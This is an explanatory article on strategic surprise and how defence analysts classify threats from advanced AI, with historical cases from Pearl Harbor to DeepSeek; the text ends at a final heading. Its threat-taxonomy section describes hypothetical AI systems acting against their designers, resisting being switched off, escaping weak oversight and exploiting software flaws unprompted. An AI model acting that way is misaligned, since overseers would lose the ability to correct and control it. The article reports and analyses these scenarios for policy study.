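# Strategic surprise and unfamiliar threats from advanced AI in defence analysis

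## What strategic surprise means and why AI raises it

A strategic surprise is an event that decision-makers did not expect, overturns the assumptions behind their plans, and forces a major response. Governments keep intelligence services largely to avoid such surprises. Part of that work, which analysts call warning, is telling leaders about a danger early enough for them to act. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes warning unusually hard because the technology changes within months and the threats may have no precedent. For example, an analyst worried that AI could find a way to track every missile submarine at sea has no earlier case to study.

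Three AI terms recur in this subject. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can write, reason and use software tools. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction; most current agents are language models with access to tools such as a web browser. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. Definitions of AGI differ, so two experts who disagree about when it will arrive may be talking about different things.

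### Tactical and strategic surprise

An ambush is a tactical surprise. It wins an advantage in one place for hours or days, and the losing side's larger plan may well survive it. The nineteenth-century Prussian theorist Clausewitz thought surprise was basically tactical, because only tactical actions involve times and distances short enough to allow it. Armies then marched too slowly to catch a whole country off guard. Arnold, in *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, says mechanised warfare and air power changed this by letting a state concentrate great force quickly.

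During the Cold War, scholars mostly reserved the term "strategic surprise" for attacks. Richard Betts, on whom Arnold draws, defined it as the victim's failure to appreciate whether, when, where or how the adversary will strike. The Iranian revolution of 1979 did not qualify under that usage because the revolutionaries were not trying to surprise Washington. Arnold finds this restriction unhelpful, since a government has to live with the consequences whatever anyone intended, and instead proposes three tests: existing strategy did not allow for the event, the event cast doubt on the premises of that strategy, and it considerably affected the division of power in the international system or a large part of it.

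The first of these is ambiguous. A strategy may omit an event because nobody warned of it or because leaders did not act on a warning. Arnold finds that in past cases someone usually foresaw the outline of what was coming but could not say when or how. Betts concluded that "without response, warning is useless." Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* likewise treats interpreting evidence, and what people then do with it, as the crucial part of the job.

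### Situational and fundamental surprise

The Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir drew a distinction that probably matters more for AI. In a situational surprise, people already believed in the danger but got a detail wrong, such as its date or place. A fundamental surprise shows that their whole picture of the situation was wrong. Wears and Webb (2014), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, list the features Lanir used to distinguish the two. A fundamental surprise refutes basic beliefs about how things work, nobody can say in advance what to look out for, and people find it hard to learn from afterwards. Advance information can also avert a situational surprise, whereas in a fundamental surprise that information is itself the surprise, because it contradicts what people believe.

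Wears and Webb give the example of a large teaching hospital whose computers went down for 67 hours. A network component had failed, an ordinary fault that resembled an outage at the hospital 13 years before. Staff replaced the part, but the system still would not start. Years earlier, a half-abandoned upgrade project had left unknown modules in the system and changed the permissions on the start-up files, so nobody in the computing department could correct them. The broken part was a situational surprise, while the discovery that the department did not understand its own system was a fundamental one. The broken part was the first explanation and was easy for managers to grasp, so the deeper lesson stayed mostly inside the computing department. Wears and Webb see a strong general tendency to reinterpret fundamental surprises as situational ones. If defence ministries share this tendency,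 they could record the early signs of an unfamiliar AI danger as technical faults.

Situational and fundamental surprises also differ in how intelligence services recover from them. In *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, Bar (2025), a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, argues that after a situational surprise, a service already has most of the sources and expertise it needs and can turn them on the enemy once the shock has passed. After a fundamental surprise, it has to build them, and extra money speeds this up only marginally. Bar's example of a situational surprise is the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in which two armies that Israel watched closely attacked it. The example of a fundamental surprise is the atomic bomb, which Japan's leaders understood in theory but thought infeasible. The distinction is less firm than these examples suggest, since Lanir developed the idea of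 fundamental surprise from a study of the same 1973 war. How a surprise is classified depends largely on which of the victim's beliefs one examines.

### Surprise from technology

In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) define a strategic technological surprise as a development relating to technology that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain, and so requires a major response. They sort such surprises into six categories, and a single case can fall under several. Most of their examples are historical, but AI could produce surprises in each category. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) provide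 material on AI for several of these categories.

- Emergence of revolutionary science or technology. AI agents might find a fast way to factor very large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects much encrypted communication.
- Timing. The thing itself is no surprise, but it comes early. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond the best human minds, may arrive as soon as next year. A defence plan that allowed until 2040 would then fail on the date alone.
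- Unintended and novel applications. A model that a company built to help biologists could help a small group design a dangerous pathogen.
- Unexpected diffusion and adoption. Planners may expect AI hacking tools from two or three major powers and meet them in the hands of militias. Generous and colleagues point out that freely downloadable models are not far behind commercial ones, and that no country controls what foreign developers release.
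- Long-term secondary effects. Technical advantage may come to rest less on scarce, highly trained people than on computing power and the energy to run it. A country that built its lead on its universities might notice only decades later.
- Compounding and cascading effects. Better sensors, cheap underwater drones and AI that sifts the data from both could each look like a modest advance, and together expose submarines that none of them could find alone.

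Langan Riekhof and Lin think the emergence of new technology is now the less likely source of surprise, because science is so open that papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early notice of what is in development. They see a greater risk in unplanned uses and slow systemic effects. SLDinfo's *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management* (2026) argues nearly the opposite about AI. A major advance in codebreaking or materials science could happen entirely inside a secure computing facility, with no missile test for a satellite to photograph and no procurement programme to trace, so the first sign of it might be its use.

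The case that Langan Riekhof and Lin examine most closely partly supports their side. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, American policymakers were shocked, but most AI researchers were not, because they had followed the publications. Officials seldom talked to these researchers. Outside observers had also assumed that better AI always required more advanced chips, while Chinese engineers, short of such chips because of American export controls, were tailoring their software to the hardware they had. The information was available, but DeepSeek wanted the world to see its product. A state that had learned to read a rival's messages would want to keep that secret, and Generous and colleagues warn against taking comfort from the absence of public announcements. Openness therefore gives decent warning of commercial AI but rather little of any discovery that loses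 its value once others know of it.

### Surprise without an enemy

In older accounts, strategic surprise usually had a perpetrator who meant to cause it. Langan Riekhof and Lin drop that condition for technology. They argue that some technologies may be so transformational that the impact matters more than the actors, and that disruption can occur without human intention. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, already covered surprises without one unified actor behind them. It draws on a senior analyst's review of more than two dozen intelligence surprises between 1939 and 2010 and sorts them into three types: sudden hostile action, the only type with such an actor; system shock, such as the abrupt collapse of a state or an economy; and tectonic transformation, a cumulative change that gathers momentum over years, as an industrial revolution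 does.

Much warning work consists of watching an opponent for preparations, such as troop movements or a change of tone in speeches. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it, need not involve a hostile government, so there may be no such preparations to observe. Any early signs would more likely appear in a developer's test results. Generous and colleagues describe a blind spot in defence planning, because it focuses on human opponents, whether states or groups, and a powerful self-directed AI system might be impossible to deter or threaten.

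Langan Riekhof and Lin use three criteria other than intent to decide whether a surprise is strategic. The surprised party must be a decision-maker responsible for the relevant policy, the disruption must be deep and widespread in at least one domain, and the event must warrant a major response. They concede that the label depends partly on how policymakers react, and is to that extent "a somewhat discretionary decision."

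The concession is hard to reconcile with the word "warrant", because a development can warrant a response that leaders never make. A slow loss of military advantage that nobody in office notices looks like a very bad strategic surprise, yet under the test of reaction it would not count until somebody reacted. The test can also err the other way, by counting a modest development as strategic because it alarmed a government. Arnold faces the same problem and accepts that the judgement is partly subjective and made in retrospect. A historian can tolerate that, but an analyst who has to warn beforehand must in effect forecast both the event and their own government's response.

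### Two clocks

To explain why AI should produce more of these surprises than other technologies, Generous and colleagues describe two clocks. One marks the pace at which a country develops its defences, and the other marks the pace of the science available to its opponents. Planners have relied on the two keeping roughly in step. For example, construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020, and the vessel is due in 2031. The navy plans to operate the class until late in the century, so the design rests on assumptions about how fast science will move over its lifetime.

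To show how such bets go wrong, they imagine an analyst in 2010 or 2015 who extends past progress in a straight line. In a long-running competition to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the most complex ones rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, it would not have reached the level of AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, until the 2070s. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year; an AI search produced nearly 400,000, or some 160 years' worth. These examples come from fields where AI is now known to have leapt ahead, and a straight line drawn in 2015 would have been accurate enough in plenty of others. They therefore show how large the error can be, but not how often it occurs.

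The economics may be the stronger argument. Suppose half a dozen mathematicians, each on $20,000 a month, look for a new way to break codes. If they are very efficient, they might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of around a million dollars. AI agents, on the paper's estimate, can generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Running them makes sense even if each attempt has only a tiny fraction of the human team's chance of success. This reasoning depends on being able to check each result at little cost. A factoring method either factors the number or fails, whereas a new missile needs flight tests, which other countries can watch. The problems best suited to mass trial by AI are therefore also the ones where outside observers can see the least.

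For decades, American analysts could judge what a rival might discover by what American scientists could do. Generous and colleagues doubt that this method still works. They write that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer could find, and that the only way to know is to try. They therefore want the national laboratories to run such searches themselves, on a large scale.

### What a surprise could upset

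The Columbia-class submarines exist to protect a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, usually a nuclear one. A government with this capability can wait in a confrontation because it could still retaliate if attacked, and its rival gains little by striking first. Crisis stability means that neither side has much incentive to strike first during a confrontation. Strategic stability also requires that the rivals have little incentive to engage in an arms race in peacetime.

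Generous and colleagues suggest that a country worried about its deterrent could prepare many different means of retaliation, so that no single weakness found by AI would defeat them all. This would help preserve its ability to respond to an attack, but they admit that it could also set off a destabilising arms race.

### Evidence about an event that has not happened

Nobody has observed the event that analysts fear most, and observing it would come too late to serve as a warning, so they rely on indirect evidence. Classifications set out what could go wrong but don't measure how likely it is. Historical cases show how other technologies affected other governments. Combat models and deterrence theory derive consequences from assumptions that a fundamental surprise would overturn. Failure analysis and experiments examine real AI systems or real people, but usually in settings much smaller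 than a war. Exercises show how officials respond to a crisis that someone has already imagined. Capability tests measure what a model can do on a set task, but not what a state or a criminal would do with it. Wartime use provides the closest evidence, but only about the systems available at the time. Expert estimates record informed belief. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports estimates from more than 100 national security practitioners.

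More data alone does not prevent strategic surprise. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, argues that the data needed to avoid surprise is often unavailable, for reasons ranging from secrecy rules to deception by an adversary's AI, and that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but not end strategic surprise. Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson (2019), in *Rethinking Resilience Analytics*, argue that the models that process the data are also limited. A model that learns from experience can correct itself when events depart from its forecasts in ways its design allows for, but it cannot revise its builders' assumptions about the world. When those assumptions are wrong, a person has to notice and build a different model. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008 to estimate influenza outbreaks from search terms, at first improved on existing methods but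 then stopped working, and Google gave it up as a stand-alone service in 2015.

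## How analysts classify the threats

Analysts can classify AI dangers even when they cannot estimate how likely they are. Since 2023, research institutes, a United Nations body and an AI company have published schemes for doing so. The schemes list much the same dangers but group them differently, mostly because they are written for different readers. Defence officials drafting a strategy want to know what they will have to cope with, while diplomats want to know what they could negotiate about.

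### What each scheme sorts by

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, classify threats by the problem a state would face. In February 2025 they published a list of five problems, all concerning artificial general intelligence (AGI). A month later, Mitre (2025) presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*.

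- Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to reply in kind.
- Systemic shifts in power. AGI might change what military strength depends on, for instance by making it easier to find forces than to hide them. Mitre reads military history as showing that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it.
- Nonexperts with dangerous weapons. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step of making a weapon. Mitre grants that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but adds that agents could take over some of the practical work.
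- Artificial entities with agency. An AGI might act on its own across the internet, against its designers' intentions, and resist attempts to switch it off.
- Instability. Countries racing towards AGI might stumble into a war, because governments act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve.

Instability is the odd one out, since it requires no AGI at all, only a belief that somebody is close to it.

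Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper sorts threats by source: rivalry between states, terrorism, or loss of control. Rivalry covers new superweapons and a shift in the basis of economic power. Terrorism covers engineered diseases and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Loss of control includes people gradually handing over more and more decisions to machines. Each source calls for its own remedy. Powerful states can deter one another, partly, the paper argues, by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorists are much harder to deter, so governments should keep large numbers of advanced chips out of their hands.

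RAND Europe produced the most elaborate scheme. In March 2024, the British defence and foreign ministries asked it how military AI might create strategic risks and opportunities. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) presents the resulting framework, developed in a one-month study that drew on interviews with 54 people from government, universities, think tanks and industry. The framework sorts AI's effects first by level. At the national level, AI affects a country's strengths, such as its economy and armed forces, and its skill in turning them into results. At the international level, the effects depend on the type of actor (a superpower, a middle power like Britain, an armed group, an AI company) and the type of contest, from peacetime alliances to nuclear war.

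Black and colleagues selected ten priority issues from this grid and graded how much harm each could do. "Significant" means an issue could put a country at a disadvantage in hostile competition short of open war. "Severe" means it could do so in a conventional war, and "catastrophic" means it could lead to a catastrophe or an existential threat. The issues include deepfakes that mislead commanders in a crisis, armed groups with biological weapons, and changes in the balance between attack and defence.

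*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, distinguishes three pathways by which AI may change relations between states. AI may change who can use force and whom they can deter, which resources national power depends on, and how well governments understand their rivals. Under these headings the paper lists twelve open technical questions rather than threats, such as how far AI will lower the cost of cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and whether it can work out secret information from information that is not secret. Pruet and colleagues chose the questions after interviewing senior national security figures. Jason Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper on the two clocks, so the two papers are not independent.

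In an earlier report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), also titled *AI and International Security*, Puscas (2023) separates risks in the technology from risks to global security. The technology risks are that AI systems may fail by themselves, enemies may attack them, and operators may trust them too much or too little. The risks to global security are miscalculation, escalation and proliferation, which here means the spread of both weapons and AI tools that armed groups could adapt. Puscas wrote for diplomats who hope to agree on confidence-building measures, such as information exchanges that make rivals less suspicious of each other.

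No single classification is required, and Puscas also describes alternatives. A 2020 RAND study sorted military AI risks into three groups: ethical and legal, operational, and strategic. In 2023, two British research centres sorted risks by the stage of an AI system's life at which things go wrong, from design to long-term use.

Several newer schemes apply older methods of risk management to AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula familiar from national security planning, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat means the people who might do harm and their capabilities, vulnerability means the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence means the resulting damage.

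In the United States, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, much as they already sort nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would have required safeguards. The Australian government instead treats AI as something that makes existing threats worse. Its 2026 review of risks to critical infrastructure calls AI a "dominant threat multiplier" in sectors such as energy, water, banking and health (Mills, *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia*, November 2026).

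### One event, several classifications

Suppose an AI company tells its government that a new model has found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software in one week. Some of the flaws are in hospital and power-grid systems, and others are in programs that armed forces use to manage supplies. Nobody has exploited them yet. None of the schemes covers this exact case, so the placements in the table are interpretations.

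| Scheme | Where the event belongs | Response that follows | What the scheme leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitre | Any of the five problems, depending on who has the model | Test its military uses and plan for the worst cases | Who repairs the software, and how fast |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Terrorism, or rivalry if a state wants the flaws as a weapon | Keep advanced chips from terrorists and deter rival states | Criminals who want money, and botched repairs |
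| Black and colleagues | The balance of attack and defence, and the empowerment of armed groups | Adopt the tool, restrict adversaries' use of it, and negotiate rules | Purely civilian effects, since the subject is military AI |
| Pruet and colleagues | Force and deterrence, with a side effect on secrecy | Measure how far the model lowers the cost of an attack | What to do before the measurements are ready |
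| Puscas | Proliferation and escalation | None directly; the scheme prepares for talks between states | The model's value to defenders |
| Federation of American Scientists | Threat, vulnerability and consequence together | Restrict broad access, strengthen defenders and prepare for failures | Which of the three to reduce first |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | A hazard level for cyberattacks | Apply the safeguards for that level | Similar models from foreign developers |

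Under the Australian approach, officials would raise their estimate of the cyber threat in every sector that uses the faulty software, without giving the event its own category. A water company would learn more about its own exposure from this than from the word "proliferation", but nobody would be examining the model itself.

The event could fit each of Mitre's five problems within a month. If the government hoards the flaws for a surprise attack, the model is a wonder weapon. If armed forces everywhere come to rely on such models, it is part of a systemic shift. If the company sells access to anyone who can pay, nonexperts gain a weapon. If the model begins exploiting the flaws unprompted, it becomes an artificial entity. If a rival government learns of the model and fears an attack, the problem is instability. The same model can fit every category because the classification depends on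 who has it and what they do next, which an analyst does not know in the first week.

The responses also conflict. SMA's summary of a later talk by Mitre, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), warns that progress on one problem may undermine progress on others. In this case, a government that keeps the software flaws secret to use as weapons leaves its own hospitals open to any criminal who finds the same flaws. If it publishes them all so that companies can repair their software, attackers who work faster than the companies can exploit the flaws first.

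A planner could also miss the event because the model might be superb at finding flaws but mediocre at most other things, so nobody would call it AGI. Pruet and colleagues call such systems "spiky AI" and give cybersecurity as their example. They place it between two simpler cases, in which AI improves either gradually with more computing power or abruptly. Mitre opened the Senate testimony by asking what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. That scenario is close to the invented event, so the weakness probably lies more in the label "AGI" than in the five problems. But a defence ministry that treats them as problems to address when AGI arrives would act too late.

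An analyst using the UNIDIR taxonomy might easily choose the wrong category. Its "cybersecurity risks" heading covers attacks on AI systems, such as copying a model by recording its answers to many questions. A model that finds flaws in other people's software belongs under proliferation, because many groups could adapt it, and perhaps under escalation if states use the flaws against each other. When two analysts report "an AI cybersecurity risk", one may therefore mean an attack on an AI system and the other an attack that uses one.

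Intelligence services sometimes keep software flaws to themselves so that they can spy through them. OpenAI's pathways show that they can lose this advantage if a model finds the same flaws, even if nobody steals a document. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, which a clever enough person or machine could discover independently. A software flaw is a technological secret, so its discovery belongs partly under force and partly under how governments understand their rivals.

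Most of the schemes sort threats, so they have no natural place for benefits. The same week of discoveries would also help the software's maintainers, if they can make the repairs in time. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, finds that AI increases the reach of traditional cyberattacks and also helps defenders find weaknesses in their own code. Black and colleagues consider opportunities alongside risks, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends giving defenders an advantage. However, none of the schemes has a category for how quickly people install repairs, which largely determines whether the event turns out well or badly.

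### Overlaps and accidents

The categories overlap in every scheme, as several of the works acknowledge. Puscas writes that clear boundaries are hard to draw and gives an example that begins as a safety failure, becomes a miscalculation and could end in escalation. A surveillance drone patrols near a disputed border. Its navigation software, trained on video footage and simulated flights, fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and villages, and the drone strays into the neighbouring country. The neighbour mistakes this for a provocation and may open fire.

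Such overlaps do little harm when an analyst is trying to understand an event. They matter more once a government assigns an office to each category, because three offices may each assume that another is responsible for the drone. They also complicate risk calculations. If a new model makes attackers 50% more capable, software 50% more vulnerable and the resulting damage 50% larger, the formula of threat times vulnerability times consequence puts risk at about 3.4 times its earlier level (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). This is a useful warning that moderate increases in each factor can produce a large increase in risk, but the calculation double-counts if the factors partly overlap. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that threat and vulnerability may blur where AI is very powerful and acts on its own. Weak oversight of such a system is a vulnerability, and if the system escapes control because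 of it, the system itself becomes the threat.

Some schemes handle accidents better than others. Suppose the software companies rush out repairs that the same AI model wrote, and one of them shuts down an early-warning radar during a border dispute. The officers watching the screens may mistake this for an attack. Puscas covers this well, as a safety failure that leads to miscalculation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the nearest heading is loss of control, which fits badly because the model did what people asked but did it wrong. Mitre's list covers the officers' alarm, as instability, but not the faulty repair. Pruet and colleagues name misperception and instability in a crisis as possible results of AI, but nearly all their questions are about what AI will be able to do rather than how it might fail.

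Writers on AGI tend to imagine a very competent machine and ask who commands it. Puscas had in mind the systems that armed forces were already acquiring, many of which fail when conditions differ from those in their training. A ministry that plans only from the lists of AGI threats would probably underestimate the risk of simple malfunction.

### From category to action

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* gives the most direct instructions. The level that examiners assign to a model determines its safeguards, so an examiner who rates the flaw-finding model one level too low in effect approves weaker protection for it. Developers have a strong incentive to argue for the lower level. Because developers currently write their own standards, the proposal would have outside examiners work inside the companies, as in bank supervision.

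The categories in *Superintelligence Strategy* also lead quickly to remedies, with deterrence for rival states and chip restrictions for terrorists. But to choose among them, a government must know whom it is dealing with. The model in the example belongs to a company, and its potential users include the company's own government. A remedy for terrorism would do nothing about a rival state that steals the model, and deterrence would not work on a criminal gang.

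The RAND Europe study gives broader advice. Black and colleagues recommend that the British government adopt AI faster and become more resilient to its misuse, slow down adversaries and raise their costs, and help shape international rules. These measures could conflict, because rivals may be less willing to discuss rules with a country that restricts their access to AI. The study's priorities also include transparency measures with China.

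Mitre offered the five problems as a rubric for judging a defence strategy, so they help officials check a strategy more than decide what to do. In a video that accompanies the testimony, Mitre adds some general tasks. Officials should learn what the technology can do now, since private companies, not the government, develop it. They should also let military users experiment with it and plan in advance for contingencies such as loss of control or a Chinese lead. These steps would help with the thousands of flaws, but they would also help with nearly any other AI surprise, and they draw little on the division into five problems.

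Puscas deliberately recommends nothing, because the report was meant to give diplomats a shared vocabulary before they discussed confidence-building measures. UNIDIR took up those measures later in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, which consulted state representatives through a workshop and surveys and then set out a framework. Pruet and colleagues address AI companies more than governments. They want the companies to find out, for example, how much today's best models speed up military science. They also suggest tracking how much AI output a country can sustain and how long it would take to turn its computers to national purposes in an emergency. OpenAI sells access to such computing, so it has some commercial interest in governments treating computing capacity as a measure of national strength.

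### Ranked lists and combined risks

Once governments have sorted their risks, they usually rank them by multiplying the probability of each risk by its consequence, and give most attention to the highest scores. In *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026) argue that officials put too much faith in these rankings. They say that the method produces "lists, not pathways" because each risk is listed separately, and nobody examines how several moderate problems could combine into one that overwhelms the government. In their view, ranking also moves risk around, because adversaries can exploit the gaps between the chosen priorities, where no department is clearly responsible.

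One of their examples is NotPetya, malicious software that several governments have attributed to Russia. In 2017 it struck computer systems in Ukraine, then spread through the networks of international companies and disrupted shipping and manufacturing far from Ukraine. A list of threats might have had separate entries for cyberattacks on Ukraine and interruptions to trade, with nothing to connect them. The thousands of flaws could cause similar trouble. A government might cope with the flaws alone, but not if they came to light during a trade dispute with the country that makes the faulty equipment, while false reports of hospital failures were spreading online.

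Coyne and colleagues would ask which combinations of pressures could overwhelm institutions, and where coordination would fail first, rather than "What are the top three threats?" They recommend a small team within Australia's Office of National Intelligence to trace how disruption could spread between sectors and to brief a cabinet committee every quarter. They also want national exercises to present several crises at once.

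A government with limited money and staff must still set priorities, and ASPI's report acknowledges that prioritisation is "politically and operationally unavoidable". The ten priority issues in the RAND Europe study form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A small team could not study all of these combinations, let alone brief ministers on them, so it would still have to rank them, though ranking combinations is better than ranking single issues.

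The criticism applies well to a hazard scale that rates one model at a time, since two models with modest ratings might do more together than either could alone. It applies less to Puscas, who traces chains from one category to another, or to Black and colleagues, who treat the effects of AI on the military balance, escalation and nuclear deterrence as interlinked. The Australian label "threat multiplier" is a crude attempt to describe an interaction. Coyne and colleagues base their argument on complexity theory, past crises and their own years in intelligence. They do not compare governments that rank their risks with governments that use another approach, so the benefit of their alternative remains a reasonable conjecture.

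### Categories without probabilities

In ordinary risk management, a risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. Puscas quotes a definition of this sort from the US standards agency, then adopts a looser one for the report: the ways in which AI may make armed conflict more likely or have other unwanted effects on international security. This is sensible, since nobody had the figures that the stricter definition requires, but the resulting taxonomy organises judgement and gives no probabilities. The other schemes do not give probabilities either, including the RAND Europe study's, which looks most like a measurement. Its grade "catastrophic" means that an issue could lead to catastrophe, whether the chance is one in three or one in a million.

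Black and colleagues count "deep uncertainty" among their most important findings and say that governments should revise the initial priorities as evidence improves. Deciding which danger is greatest takes an argument beyond the classification itself, such as those about the race for AGI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The number of categories given to a threat does not show how likely it is, so a scheme with three headings for terrorism and one for accidents does not imply that terrorism is three times as likely.

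Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control appear in many of the schemes, but this overlap doesn't show that several teams found the same dangers independently, because the schemes come from a small group of connected analysts. Puscas interviewed Hendrycks, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Pruet and colleagues cite both that work and the RAND Europe study. The agreement is good evidence of what informed people worry about, but much weaker evidence of what will happen.

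A scheme based on expert interviews will tend to contain the dangers that experts already have in mind. It can therefore help with a situational surprise, but a fundamental one is more likely to fit none of the categories, or to look at first like a routine entry in one of them. An analyst who received the report of thousands of flaws might correctly file it under cybersecurity but never ask whether a model with this ability has also changed what a government can keep secret.

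## What past technological surprises show

Intelligence archives contain many reports that analysts filed correctly without recognising their significance. Historians have studied some of these cases closely. The cases offer the fullest evidence available on how governments come to be surprised, although none involves a technology that changes as fast as AI.

### Signals and noise

The classic study is Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which examines Japan's attack on the American naval base in Hawaii in December 1941. It separates signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the irrelevant or contradictory information around them. In hindsight the signals look strong. American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages. According to a Hoover Institution account, Washington learned on 3 December that Japanese diplomatic posts were to destroy their codes. Three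 days later, FBI agents in Honolulu saw consulate staff burning papers.

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, no person or agency had all the signals at once. The few officials who saw the decoded messages saw them briefly, and each assumed that the others would interpret them the same way. Officials in Washington expected a seaborne attack somewhere, but none of their last-minute lists of targets included Pearl Harbor, and no attack had followed three earlier alerts that year. Technology also contributed to the surprise. American officers thought the harbour was too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft, but Japan had fitted its torpedoes with wooden fins that kept them from diving into the mud.

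Wohlstetter concluded that governments have to make plans that work without certainty. In the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, the intelligence officer L. B. Kirkpatrick called this too gloomy, because post-war reforms had removed many of the weaknesses of 1941. By then the United States had a central agency to bring scattered signals together, but it had already missed the Soviet atomic bomb.

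### The Soviet bomb

In July 1948, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. It called mid-1950 the earliest "remotely possible" date (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Atomic Archive). Analysts repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later. The test came about four years before the most probable date and less than one year before the earliest, although Langan Riekhof and Lin, who cite the 1948 estimate, put the error at five years or more.

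*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that the analysts relied on one measure that seemed solid, the supply of uranium. That reliance, rather than noise, was the main problem in this case. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, with a uranium content of 50% or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. Washington and London had also bought up foreign sources and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts therefore believed that a shortage of uranium would hold back the Soviet programme, whatever it gained from spies or captured German scientists.

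Better evidence came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In January 1947, a source reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of this purity was used to extract uranium metal from ore, and in such quantities it had no other plausible use. CIA analysts calculated that Soviet factories could be using the shipments to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and saw that this was more than known Soviet reserves could support. They still kept their estimate of the reserves, which came from pre-war geological surveys. The Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

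Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly physicists and engineers, trusted geological data more than reports from secret sources. They also based their timetable on the American project. But Soviet scientists had the advantage of knowing for certain that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known. The office wrote roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

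The US government had at least prepared for its forecast to be wrong. Burr recounts in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that an interim network to detect nuclear tests was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, although analysts did not expect a Soviet test soon. American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet test within days.

### Sputnik and DeepSeek

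The US government had ample warning of the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, although the launch is often called an intelligence failure. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, show that in 1955 American intelligence expected a simple Soviet satellite by 1958, and that by March 1957 it judged a launch possible before the end of the year. According to a CIA summary of its files, the agency's scientific office reported in June that a launch was imminent. Ryan and Keeley wrote for the CIA's own journal, and Code and Dagger (2017), in *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, found something of a "told you so" in their article. But the estimates are hard to dismiss because they date from before the launch.

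President Eisenhower underestimated how the public would react to Sputnik. The White House had chosen a scientifically ambitious satellite programme over an army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier, partly to keep the project separate from military missiles. CIA officials had warned since 1954 that whoever launched the first satellite would gain great prestige. After the Soviet launch, the public panicked about Soviet missiles, and within months the government set up a new agency for advanced military research, now called DARPA. The responsible officials had expected the launch, but the reaction at home overturned their assumptions and forced a major response.

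DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 resembles Sputnik in some ways. American policymakers did not expect it, and, as Langan Riekhof and Lin note, it overturned their assumption that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. R1 therefore meets two parts of the definition of a strategic surprise, but the third, a major response, is doubtful. The chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, and several governments banned the app from official devices, but the US government did not abandon export controls or create anything comparable to DARPA. R1 was probably more a shock to opinion than a strategic surprise.

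The misjudgement behind the shock resembled the one in 1949. In both cases, outsiders judged a rival's progress by its access to a scarce input they were trying to deny it, uranium in 1949 and advanced chips more recently, and underestimated how well its engineers could manage with less.

### Known weapons in unexpected numbers

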